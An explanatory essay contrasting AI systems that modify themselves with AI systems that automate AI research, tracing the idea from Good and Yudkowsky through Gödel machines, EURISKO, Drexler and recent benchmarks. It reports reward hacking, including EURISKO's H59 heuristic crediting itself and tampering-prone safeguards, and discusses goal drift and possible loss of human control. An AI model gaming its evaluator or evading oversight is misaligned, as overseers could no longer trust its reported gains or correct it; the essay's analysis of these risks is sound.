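# Self-modification within one AI model compared with AI systems automating AI research

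## Two different loops called self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, an improved AI system helps make the next improvement. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even cleverer machines. He called the outcome an "intelligence explosion", a term that now means very rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI.

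People use "self-improvement" for two different processes. In one, an AI changes its own weights or running code and continues as the changed system. In the other, AI systems do the work of AI researchers and produce a better method or a new model. Much of the disagreement over how fast AI could improve, and over whether anyone would notice in time, comes from people having different processes in mind.

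### The parts of an AI system

A model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or sound and computes a response. Its response depends on its weights, which are numbers (usually many billions of them) set during training. A training run starts with random numbers or an earlier model's weights. It gives the model a huge supply of examples and tasks, scores each response, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have scored better. A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. When it ends, the developer normally freezes the weights, and every user then talks to a copy with the same weights.

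A model alone turns one input into one output. To make it useful, engineers put it inside a scaffold, or harness, which is the code that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and search procedure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word "agent" for a model running in a loop inside such a scaffold. The scaffold is ordinary software, so an engineer can read it line by line, which nobody can usefully do with billions of weights. The agent can also read and edit it.

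A successor is a model that replaces the one that helped build it. Its developer may train it on much of the same data and sell it under the same name with a higher version number, but its weights come from a separate training run.

Any claim of improvement requires a way to measure it, so Chen and colleagues define self-improvement only relative to an evaluator, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a human rater or another model acting as judge. A system may raise its score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. The usual precaution is to test the system on held-out problems, which it never sees during the changes.

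### The two loops and three questions that sort them

In-place self-modification is an AI changing its own weights or running code and continuing as the changed system. Research automation is AI systems doing the tasks of AI research and development, with a better method or a new model as the result. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the research tasks roughly by job title. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code, watch the experiments for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets.

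A case can be classified by what changes, who or what makes the change, and whether the changed system then makes the next one. In pure in-place self-modification, a running system changes itself and then makes the next change. In pure research automation, AI agents, perhaps working with people, change a training method or produce a new set of weights, and the next change comes only after the new model has taken over the agents' jobs.

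A loop's generation time is the time from using a system to using its improved version. Automating research requires labour to come up with ideas and code them, and also experiment compute, the computing power used to try those ideas out. A system that edits itself also needs some computing power to test its edits, but how much depends on what it edits.

### One fault repaired by either route

Suppose a company's model gives answers that run too long.

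The in-place route involves only the deployed model, which searches its recent conversations for answers that users asked it to shorten. It writes shorter versions of a few hundred of them and uses these to run a small training update on its own weights. It then checks on a held-out test that its answers are still correct, and keeps the update if they are. The next user talks to the edited model. If its answers are now too curt, the edited model fixes that too.

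By the research route, a few hundred copies of the model work as research agents. Some of them read transcripts and trace the fault to the scoring rule in training, which has been giving higher marks to longer answers. Others write a penalty into the rule:

new score = old score − λ × max(0, L − 300)

Here L is the length of the answer in words and λ is the penalty for each word beyond 300. With λ at 0.001, an answer of 800 words loses half a point. The penalty doesn't apply to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, because shortening it might make the answers worse. The agents try several values of λ on small models, using experiment compute for each, and pick one that shortens answers without reducing accuracy. The company then trains a successor under the new rule. The old model, whose copies did this research, still writes answers as long as before.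 The loop is complete only when copies of the successor take over as the research agents.

Either route can end in reward hacking, for instance if the model learns to save words by dropping necessary warnings. The in-place route leaves the company with one altered model and whatever record the model kept of the edit, while the research route leaves it with a scoring rule, a set of experimental results and two models to compare.

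### Why a better answer is not yet a loop

Many papers describe a model as self-improving when it drafts an answer, criticises the draft and writes a better one. This counts as neither loop, because the model answers the next question with the same weights and code as before, so there is no changed system to make the next change. Chen and colleagues order self-improvement methods by how long their effects last. The effect of refining an answer ends with the episode. Test-time training, which adjusts the weights during use to suit the current query or session, lasts for the session. Changes to the scaffold accumulate indefinitely.

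Keeping the change is necessary, but some researchers require more. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) requires that a retained modification change how the next improvement comes about. A model that repeatedly updates its memory or weights under a fixed rule does not meet this requirement. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), likewise holds that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. According to *ReSI* (2026), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had earlier distinguished between self-modification, self-improvement within a fixed algorithm, and recursive self-improvement, in which each version is better than the last at optimising the versions after it.

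By this stricter standard, the long-winded model is a weak example on both routes. The changed system does make the next change, but a terser model is not obviously better at editing weights or designing penalties. Doing a task well and improving the system that does it are different skills, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* notes that the best agent at a given moment may not produce the strongest descendants. Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense used here requires only that the improved system helps with the next step. An argument for runaway growth must also establish how much better the system has become at helping.

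### Borderline cases

When a model writes training data, the type of loop depends on which model is trained on the data, which could be identical in both cases. If the same model is trained on it, that model's own weights change and the updated model can write the next batch. This is close to in-place self-modification, although people have usually chosen the update procedure and decided when to run it. If a new model is trained on it, writing the data is a form of research automation. For example, Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that at the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck spoke of a loop in which the previous model helps to generate data for the next generation. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that AI already improves its successors' training data.

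An agent that rewrites its scaffold does not change its weights, but this still counts as in-place self-modification because the scaffold is running code and the rewritten agent continues from there, as in the STOP and Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. Chen and colleagues consider scaffold editing the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. Its obvious limit is that the model inside the scaffold proposes every rewrite, and that model's abilities stay the same.

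The hardest case to classify is an AI that improves the chips or code used to run it. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better algorithms, and Transformer reports that these include algorithms for training the models it runs on. A faster chip design or piece of training code doesn't change the agent's weights or scaffold. The same model gives the same answers sooner, or more copies of it run on the same hardware. Toner and colleagues count the design and manufacture of better hardware as AI research and development wherever it helps to improve AI, so this case is research automation by their definition, which seems right. The system still benefits from its own work because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, a more efficient algorithm has much the same effect as more chips. The system can first do more work per day, and only later becomes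 more capable, through a cheaper or larger training run.

### How official and scholarly definitions differ

On 30 November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Technical primer*, which uses "AI R&D automation" to mean the growing delegation of research work to AI. The primer notes that people often reserve "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, in which no human intervention is needed. This usage depends on how much people still do, so a company whose AI systems trained one separate successor after another with no human help would qualify, even if no model ever changed its own weights. An agent that rewrote its own code every night would not qualify if it had to wait each morning for an engineer's approval.

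Other official and popular uses of the term also depend on how much of the work humans do. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, published by Axios, Scribner (2026) defines it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. A US House bill on tracking "self-improving AI" is about research automation. According to Congressman Pat Harrigan's office, AI companies that voluntarily partner with the federal standards agency NIST on evaluations would share estimates of how much AI they use in internal research, including work without human review. Toner and colleagues set no threshold and count any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation to some degree. They deliberately do not separate AI that assists a researcher from AI that replaces one.

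Chen and colleagues classify each method by what the system improves and who validates the improvement. The four possible targets are the system's behaviour in deployment, its weights through a training phase, its evaluator, and the research process itself. For validation, a person may review every change ("human in the loop"), people may audit the outcomes of an automatic signal and control deployment ("human on the loop"), or the system may generate, validate and apply its changes with no human review ("closed loop"). Nearly all the papers they surveyed fall in the "human on the loop" group.

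This grid reflects the difference between the two loops. In-place self-modification falls under the deployment and training categories, while research automation has its own category, in which, as Chen and colleagues put it, improvement compounds "across systems, not within one". Their main distinction, however, is between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. A fully automated laboratory that trained each successor against the same fixed set of tests would therefore count as recursive self-improvement in AISI's sense but as bounded self-refinement in theirs. The grid also classifies each improvement separately. If a single system improved its answers, then its evaluator, then its research method, it would fill three separate cells, and Chen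 and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme does not record that all three belong to the same system.

Some writers want to reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that alters itself. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen objects to using it for automated research, arguing that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI risk writer who popularised it, meant an AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, distinguishes an "easy" version, in which AIs doing research build a better successor, from a "hard" version, in which an AI redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals. The "hard" version is narrower than in-place self-modification because it excludes a model that only changes the values of its weights.

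Part of this disagreement is over the word "self". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to, and the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes human researchers, laboratories, computing infrastructure and the organisations that deploy successor models. A system defined that broadly improves itself when it trains a new model. If the system is only a single set of weights, the same event is one model helping to build another.

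### A boundary of degree

Real systems differ by degree in several respects. People may do all, some or none of the work. According to AISI, agents currently write code and run experiments, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Systems also differ in how much of themselves they are allowed to edit, from a memory file to the scaffold, the weights or the rule that governs the editing. They differ too in how closely the new system continues the old one. A model is plainly the same system after a small weight update, and plainly a different one if it was trained from scratch. But a company can also start a long training run from the old model's weights, and whether the result is a changed model or a successor is then partly a matter of judgment.

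One participant in the LessWrong discussion raises a case that falls between the two loops. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a scaffold around its model Claude, and by that participant's account it writes most of the code used to improve Claude Code. As in self-modification, the change is to a scaffold, and later copies of the model work inside the new version. As in research automation, copies of the model make the change alongside human engineers. The case is closer to research automation because the change reaches users as a new release, and no running copy has to keep running inside the scaffold it has just rewritten. If the company cut the release cycle to a few minutes and dropped the human review, the process would differ little from an agent editing its own scaffold.

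## The view that an AI rewriting itself is the decisive loop

Some writers on AI risk hold that people set the pace of AI progress, however good their tools, until an AI can improve the algorithms it thinks with. After that, they argue, each improvement helps the system find the next, and it could soon become far more capable than its makers. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, expected this process to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

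Yampolskiy (2015) writes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that computer scientists have dreamed of self-improving software since their field began. The argument that such software would undergo runaway self-improvement starts with Good.

### Good's argument fits both loops

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities", the machine "could design even better machines", and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" result.

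The last step of his argument needs an assumption he did not supply. A machine that is better than people at designing machines will produce a better one than people could, but the process continues only if each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the intelligence of what the machine can design next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls this assumption the "proportionality thesis", a term he takes from the philosopher David Chalmers.

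Good's wording does not require the machine to alter itself. He had already written in 1959, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine", which sounds like an engineer designing a separate machine. In the 1965 paper he also predicts that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines, which suggests a line of successors. But a machine that designed a better version of its own program and then loaded it would also satisfy the argument, and later writers have leaned towards this reading. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, say Good proposed that machines would become smart enough "to make themselves smarter".

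So Good's argument, if it works, works for either loop. Anyone who thinks self-rewriting is special needs a further reason, and Yudkowsky supplied one.

### Seed AI and the improver

A seed AI is a system designed to gain most of its intelligence by improving itself. To explain why this would be new, Yudkowsky sorted the causes of any solved problem into five levels. The object level is the job itself, such as building a bridge. The next level is knowledge, such as how gravity works, followed by metaknowledge, which is knowledge of how to find things out (his main example is science). The cognitive level is the algorithms that do the thinking, which in people are hidden in the brain. The top level, the metacognitive, is whatever built those algorithms. Natural selection built them in people, and programmers build them in an AI.

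Suppose someone asks an AI to write a chess program. It writes the program, and its own programming ability stays the same. Then suppose someone asks it for a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI uses X for its own memory. It solves this like any other object-level problem, but it can then install the result in itself, which is a job its programmers used to do. It then has a better memory for working on later problems, including how to improve its own design further. Yudkowsky describes this as the metacognitive level collapsing into the object level.

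People often reply that humanity already improves itself, since farming fed more inventors and science taught them better methods. Yudkowsky insisted that this differs from "rewriting your own source code in RAM" (a computer's working memory). Farming, science and computers increased what people knew or how many of them could specialise, but didn't change the brain. In 2013 he argued that people have never been able to reinvest their gains in larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms, whereas an AI could. He compared the change to an investor who stops spending the interest on a bond and starts using it to buy more bonds.

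How much this matters depends on how much the cognitive level contributes, and Yudkowsky thought people badly underrate it because they can't observe it. He noted that the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, yet humans can build vastly more than chimpanzees can. He also argued that older AI programs, into which researchers typed facts by hand, achieved almost nothing because they lacked the hidden algorithms that make use of facts. Both examples support the claim that better thinking algorithms are very valuable. They are weaker evidence that an AI could find such algorithms, since the human ones evolved by natural selection over hundreds of millions of years.

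The ability to rewrite its own code doesn't guarantee that a program will keep improving. An optimising compiler rewrites other programs to run faster, and a programmer can apply it to itself. Yudkowsky noted that it then gets one boost, perhaps 50%, and never improves again. The first pass makes the compiler faster but gives it no new optimisations, so a second pass has no further effect.

For the same reason, Yudkowsky did not think access to its own code was enough for an AI to start an intelligence explosion. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the same week, he wrote that the AI must also be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook, meaning that it must do AI theory as well as human researchers do. This weakens the contrast with research automation, because an AI with that ability could also design a separate successor. By 2013 his working notion of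 self-improvement included an AI rewriting its code, writing "an entirely new AI", building a better chip factory or earning money to rent more computers. His 2008 posts do contain the narrow sense that some readers take from them, but he did not keep to it.

Yudkowsky argued for preferring one improving mind to a large staff of AI researchers on the grounds that four chimpanzees do not add up to a human. A thousand scientists may between them have read every paper in a field, but they exchange ideas through words, which convey little at a time, and he doubted that they could connect those papers as well as one mind that had read them all. If he is right, a company gets much less from running many copies of a model than it would from one deeply improved model. The analogy is suggestive, but nobody has observed a mind fifty times the size of a human one, and copies of a model have some advantages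 over scientists. They start with identical training, can check each other's work without tiring, and can hand over complete records of what they did.

### The Gödel machine

Yudkowsky's seed AI was a sketch, but Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) had already given a mathematical design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only if it first proves that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 work showed how a formal statement can refer to itself.

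The machine begins with an ordinary program for its job, such as a learning algorithm that controls a robot, and a second program called the proof searcher. It also holds axioms that state how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what computing resources each instruction uses, what the designers know about the environment, and what the machine's initial code is. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, much as some programs can print their own text.

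The axioms also define the goal, in the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to any state of the machine and its surroundings. Schmidhuber's usual choice is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Here r(t) is the reward at the present time step, T is the machine's last step, and E is the expected value given the possibilities the axioms allow for the environment. The function also accounts for the resources used in computation, so an hour spent searching for proofs is worthwhile only if the expected benefit justifies the resources used.

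The proof searcher then tries out short programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic, so an invalid step cannot get in. Alongside each proof the searcher holds a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls the switchprog. It is looking for a theorem of one particular form, the target theorem:

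u(switch to the new program at time t₁) > u(keep the present program at time t₁)

Once it has a proof, the machine checks that t₁ has not passed, waits until t₁ and hands control to the switchprog. The switchprog may replace everything, including the proof searcher that found the proof.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that such a machine will not take the first small gain and thereby miss a larger one. Keeping the present program means continuing to search, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes the value of any better rewrite that the search would find later. A proof that switching is better than keeping the present program therefore also proves that switching is better than waiting. The proof covers the effects on later self-changes as well. Schmidhuber remarked that all the "meta-levels" of the system collapse into one, and Yudkowsky wrote something very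 similar five years later. The guarantee assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it depends on how accurately they describe the world.

The demand for proof has also kept the design out of practical use. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so there are some real improvements the machine will never be able to adopt. In practice, limited time and memory are a more serious problem. As Schmidhuber acknowledged, the machine gets no benefit from an improvement if it can't prove the improvement's value with the resources it has. Some proofs are easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to carry out, the machine can prove the change is worthwhile without calculating its exact future reward. But most improvements in machine learning are harder to prove. Whether a new training rule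 will make a model write better code depends on facts about code, data and users that nobody has put into axioms, so engineers find out by trying it.

The search can also take a very long time. Schmidhuber proved that his searcher needs at most a constant multiple of the time that the best proof-writing program would need, but that constant, which is one divided by the probability the searcher initially assigns to the program, can be huge. If each step of a program is a choice among 10 instructions, a 50-step program starts with a probability of 1 in 10⁵⁰, and the searcher may take about 10⁵⁰ times as long as the program would take alone. Reusing earlier proof methods can shorten the search, but only after the first successes. Later systems that borrow the name, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, test their rewrites instead of proving that they are improvements.

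### EURISKO

Two decades before Schmidhuber's design, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had a working program that changed some of its own rules. It grew out of AM, his 1976 mathematical discovery program, which combined and altered concepts using heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. Haase recalled in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem close, but that no automated super-mathematicians followed. According to Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, the trouble was apparently that AM could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it uncovered.

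Lenat built EURISKO to fix this. *EURISKO* (1983) describes how he stored each heuristic in the same format as any other concept, so that heuristics could examine and rewrite heuristics. By the standard of the compiler example, heuristics were the right thing to rewrite, because a better heuristic can make the program better at finding heuristics.

EURISKO did very well at an outside task, the Traveller war game. Lenat entered it in a national tournament in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. He and his colleagues described the game to the program in 146 hand-made entries, and it searched fleet designs for over a thousand hours of computer time. Its fleet won in 1981, although nobody on the project had played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won in 1982.

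EURISKO was less successful at improving itself. Lenat had stored the program's control code as editable concepts, hoping that EURISKO would improve it. He reported that this "has always resulted in bugs", which he attributed to the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. On another occasion, a new heuristic, H59, rose almost to the highest possible score. The researchers later found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. This early case of reward hacking was hard to stop because the rules had full access to the code, including any safeguards in it. Lenat finally added a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

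The form of the rules was a further obstacle. At first each heuristic contained big blocks of Lisp code, around 60 lines on average, and mechanical changes to these nearly always produced useless rules. AM had avoided the problem by luck, because a short piece of Lisp often expresses a sensible mathematical idea, and changing it slightly often produces another. Over six years Lenat's team broke the heuristics into many labelled parts of about 3 lines each, after which a high percentage of the altered rules were useful. EURISKO helped to extend the scheme, adding about one new kind of part for every seven heuristics it found, but people did the main redesign.

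Lenat was optimistic in 1983, but Yudkowsky later judged that EURISKO improved some of its heuristics, used those to make a few further improvements, and then stalled. He attributed this to its ability being so far below a human programmer's that it could not improve itself any further. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to test on weak systems, since any program that stalls can be said to have started below the threshold. EURISKO does show, more narrowly, that full access to its own code did not help it improve the control code, because it lacked the necessary programming knowledge.

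### The objection from unreadable weights

Today's models program well, but most of their capability lies in weights that neither they nor anyone else can read as a program.

In the memory example, the classic argument assumes that algorithm X is a distinct piece of code with a known purpose, so a seed AI can swap it for something better. A language model has no such piece. Training spreads whatever serves as its memory across a vast number of weights, many of which also contribute to other abilities. The code that runs the weights is short and readable, but a deep change to it usually means training the weights again, which is more like building a successor. A model also doesn't gain knowledge of its weights just by running on them.

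Advocates of seed AI anticipated part of this. The LessWrong wiki entry *Recursive self improvement* warns that self-improvement would be harder for neural networks than for systems designed for it. In another post of December 2008, *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky considered a mind that does many tasks well but can't really modify itself. He thought researchers were unlikely to push such a mind smoothly up to average human ability, and granted that it would count against him to some degree if they did. The history of language models resembles this scenario fairly closely, at least until models began to do AI research. His analysis ruled out the next stage, in which people push such a mind well beyond the human level and it still gains no insight into its own workings and sets off no intelligence explosion.

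Good's argument never relied on readable code. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and his argument requires only a machine that is good at designing machines. Someone defending the self-rewriting view can point this out, but it only supports the claim that AI systems could design their successors and doesn't give self-rewriting a special role.

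A stronger reply is that a capable model could learn to interpret its own weights. Interpretability researchers already try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute, and an AI would have advantages in this work. Yudkowsky described biological brains as "undocumented spaghetti code" that takes great medical ingenuity to read, let alone edit. Weights are undocumented too, but a computer can read each one exactly, change it in a copy of the model, measure the effect and undo the change. Much of the work might be repetitive, such as inspecting and adjusting millions of small circuits, which an AI could do without tiring. If interpretability became good enough to support such edits, the seed AI argument would become much more convincing.

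That condition is far from certain, because a model could understand a fault without knowing how to fix it. A model that found its working memory too small, for example, would still have to discover how to enlarge it without damaging something else. So far, gains in AI capability have come mostly from more computing power, better training methods and many experiments, with little from reading weights and editing them by hand. A model would also have to study its own weights much as an outside researcher would, with tools, hypotheses and tests on copies, so it would need to be good at AI research before it could edit itself well.

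A model might also change itself without understanding the change, by running further training on its own weights. Yudkowsky's account of evolution gives this some support, since natural selection had no insight into brains and still produced human intelligence, with no sign of diminishing returns. But selection only tried small variations on what already existed. He expected the very fast part of an intelligence explosion to come from insight, which lets a designer skip most of the search, and a model that trains itself without understanding the changes would lack that advantage.

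The remaining possibility is that AI researchers design a new kind of model whose workings can be understood from the start. Such a model could replace its own memory algorithm, as Yudkowsky imagined. But it would also be a product of research automation, so when it arrived would depend on how good AI systems become at studying and building other models.

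## The view that automated research is the decisive loop

Other writers start from how AI already improves. Companies get better models through research and development, which consists of many separate tasks that AI systems can take over one by one. If that continues, AI could come to improve AI very quickly without any model inspecting its own workings, and people waiting for a model to rewrite itself would be watching for the wrong event.

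### Drexler's case for improvement without a self

The fullest argument for this view is in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a long technical report by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its central argument is that if advances in AI will let people automate every human task, a bit at a time, they will also let people automate every AI research task, because the research tasks people still do are human tasks. Each step speeds up the research, which produces better AI that can take on more of the remaining tasks. In slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler called research and development "a bunch of tasks to automate".

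The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on its first premise, and a reader who doubts that premise can reject the conclusion. The argument also doesn't show how fast the process would go or which tasks would be automated first. Drexler intended this generality. He expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come", but thought partial automation could still greatly speed up the testing of people's ideas.

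Drexler used "service" to mean any task that an AI system performs for a client, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. One possible service is developing new services. A collection of AI systems that included this service could eventually supply any ability on request. He called this comprehensive AI services. The collection would be general even if no single program in it was.

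Drexler then argued that a self-transforming agent would add very little. The tasks of AI research are loosely coupled, so a program that searches for better network designs does not need to know how to lay out a chip. Packing all these skills into one agent makes the engineering harder, because "drawing a conceptual boundary around a system does not simplify its contents". An agent able to improve itself without limit would have to contain the equivalent of a fully automated AI laboratory.

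His point about timing is even more persuasive. Before anyone could build a self-improving agent, they would have somewhat weaker systems that were already good at AI development, and they would use those for ordinary research. By the time a seed AI became possible, automated research would already be moving fast. This reverses the order Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008, in which the self-rewriting machine came first and caused the rapid progress.

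Keeping development separate from use also has a practical advantage. A fleet of self-driving cars can cover millions of miles in a day. If every car modified itself, each would learn only from its own journeys. A central developer can pool data from the whole fleet, train and test a new version, and send it to every car.

Part of Drexler's 2019 picture now looks dated. He emphasised diverse, specialised tools, whereas today a single language model can read papers, write code and judge results. His later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, gives language models a large role as general interfaces that understand requests and operate other tools. He keeps his main claim and dismisses the single self-modifying entity as a "legacy view" that predates modern AI. He argues that progress speeds up because tools remove friction at many points in the research process. He expects a small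 gain from removing one bottleneck and a revolution from removing all of them.

### What AI workers would replace

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark makes the strongest recent case that this is close. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he has a good view of the subject and a stake in it, but he argues mainly from public test results. In May 2026, he estimated an over 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

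To see what that would involve, suppose a company wants its next model to be better at repairing faulty software.

The work begins with choosing an idea. Researchers read papers and old results, study the current model's failures, and decide which explanation should get computing power. They might notice that the model stops at the first fix that seems to work, and propose training it to keep checking. An AI worker would replace the person who reads and proposes, and eventually the manager who allocates the chips. People still do most of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI agents, reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write.

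Next, someone has to turn the idea into software by changing the training program and building whatever is needed to test the change at scale. Here the AI worker replaces a research engineer. Clark reports that the best score on SWE-Bench, a test in which models fix real reported problems in software projects, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026.

The team then tries the change on small models, because a mistake there wastes little compute. It trains some models with the new rule and some without it, varies the settings, and compares the results. An AI worker would launch these runs, read the logs, find out why one of them crashed and pick the next setting to try, but the experiments would still need compute. CORE-Bench tests a related skill, which is getting the code behind a published paper to run and reading off its results. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about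 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

If the idea survives, the company needs data and training environments. An environment is a set of tasks with an automatic way of scoring attempts. Here it might contain thousands of broken programs, each with hidden tests that a repaired version must pass. AI workers would replace the people who collect and clean the data, invent the tasks and write the scoring code. The work is delicate, because a model that finds a way to pass the tests without repairing the program will learn to cheat.

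During the large training run, people mostly keep the chips running. Engineers watch for hardware failures, sudden rises in error and signs of bad behaviour, and sometimes go back to an earlier saved copy. Others write kernels, the low-level code that fits operations such as matrix multiplication to a particular chip. AI workers could do both jobs. Clark reports that in one Anthropic test, where a model speeds up a small training program, the average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster. But the run still occupies the chips until it ends, however good the workers are.

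Evaluation comes last. Researchers write new tests and read samples of the model's work to judge whether the improvement is real. For example, the model may have learned to check its repairs, or only to write longer explanations of them. An AI worker would replace these researchers, and in a fully automated company it would also decide whether to release the model, a decision people still make at OpenAI.

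All this assumes that competent work on known kinds of task is enough. Clark thinks it mostly is. He says the field advances through "meat and potatoes" engineering, in which people take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Radical ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are rare. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, improves about threefold a year or more, and they similarly attribute this largely to the accumulation of many small changes.

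Clark wrote in May that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas. Results since then suggest he was too cautious, at least in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list, among other examples, an AI proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time, and a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts. However, these results are weaker evidence about the first step in the pipeline than about the others, because a machine can check a proof but usually can't check the value of a research direction.

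### Why no worker has to read the weights

At each of these steps, an AI worker handles the same materials as a human researcher: papers, code, logs and scores. The training program changes the weights, after calculating which way to shift each one. Drexler recalls in his essay that researchers once worked out the formulas for this calculation by hand for each new family of models, until tools such as Theano automated it. An AI worker that designs a better scoring rule needs to know only that training will push the model towards higher scores, not which weights will move or why.

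Human researchers have built every generation of language models without being able to interpret the weights of any of them. AI systems doing the research could make progress in the same way, though understanding the weights would surely help. The objection that most weakened the seed AI argument, that no one can interpret the weights, therefore does little to weaken the argument for automated research.

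The worker and the product can also be different models. PostTrainBench, one of the tests Clark cites, gives an AI agent a small open model, such as Qwen 3 1.7B or Gemma 3 4B, and asks it to raise that model's score on a particular benchmark by further training. The best workers as of April 2026 were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4. The models they trained averaged 25% to 28%, against 51% for the versions tuned by the small models' own developers. The workers' own weights didn't change, so the test separates skill at improving a model from any special access a model has to itself. It isn't a closed loop, however, because the small models wouldn't replace the workers that trained them.

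The forum post *Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI* divides recursive self-improvement (RSI) by whether the thinking that makes the improvement happens in the same entity as the thinking being improved. When they happen in different entities, as in automated research, the post argues that the results pass more easily between copies, models and companies. A better scoring rule can help any model trained with it, but an edit to one model's weights may be useless in another. Automated research is also easier to spread over many workers.

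The same post gives a reason to expect less from automated research. People have already done a great deal of ordinary AI research, so the easy discoveries may be gone, while a model that could inspect and alter its own thinking would be searching new ground. Both points are conjectures, but the second suggests that self-rewriting would have to supply improvements no outside researcher could find in order to outpace a large automated laboratory.

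### The dispute over the term

Lermen complains that the term "recursive self-improvement" is misused. Yudkowsky expected a very fast takeoff because he imagined an AI that could see how its own thinking worked and edit it directly, with quick feedback. Lermen argues that automated researchers might mostly curate data, tune settings and improve training environments, much as people do, without understanding the model they are working on. Using the same term for both processes may lead people to expect an equally fast takeoff from automated research, even though it lacks the ability to understand and directly edit its own thinking that Yudkowsky's conclusion depended on.

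Lermen also thinks the two processes would affect an AI's goals differently. A system that understood how its own preferences were stored might be able to preserve them through an edit. A system that trains a successor faces the same difficulty as its human makers, and the goals could drift a little with each generation. The successor might also reward-hack the environments its less capable predecessor designed. Lermen still predicts that automated research will substantially speed up AI development, and that either process will by default end in the loss of human control.

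The history of the term supports Lermen only in part. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), which collects definitions from Good onwards, quotes a 2007 text in which Yudkowsky describes a seed AI as designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Listing the last two separately suggests that he meant different things by them. Still, the sentence is about one AI working on itself, which is closer to Lermen's reading than to current usage.

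The label is now used broadly. The programmer Simon Willison, on his weblog (2026), applies it when AI systems help to train their successors. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it even when people still do almost all the work. Some technical papers still use the narrower sense. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), for example, requires a system to help modify itself, keep the modifications and then use the revised system to go on improving.

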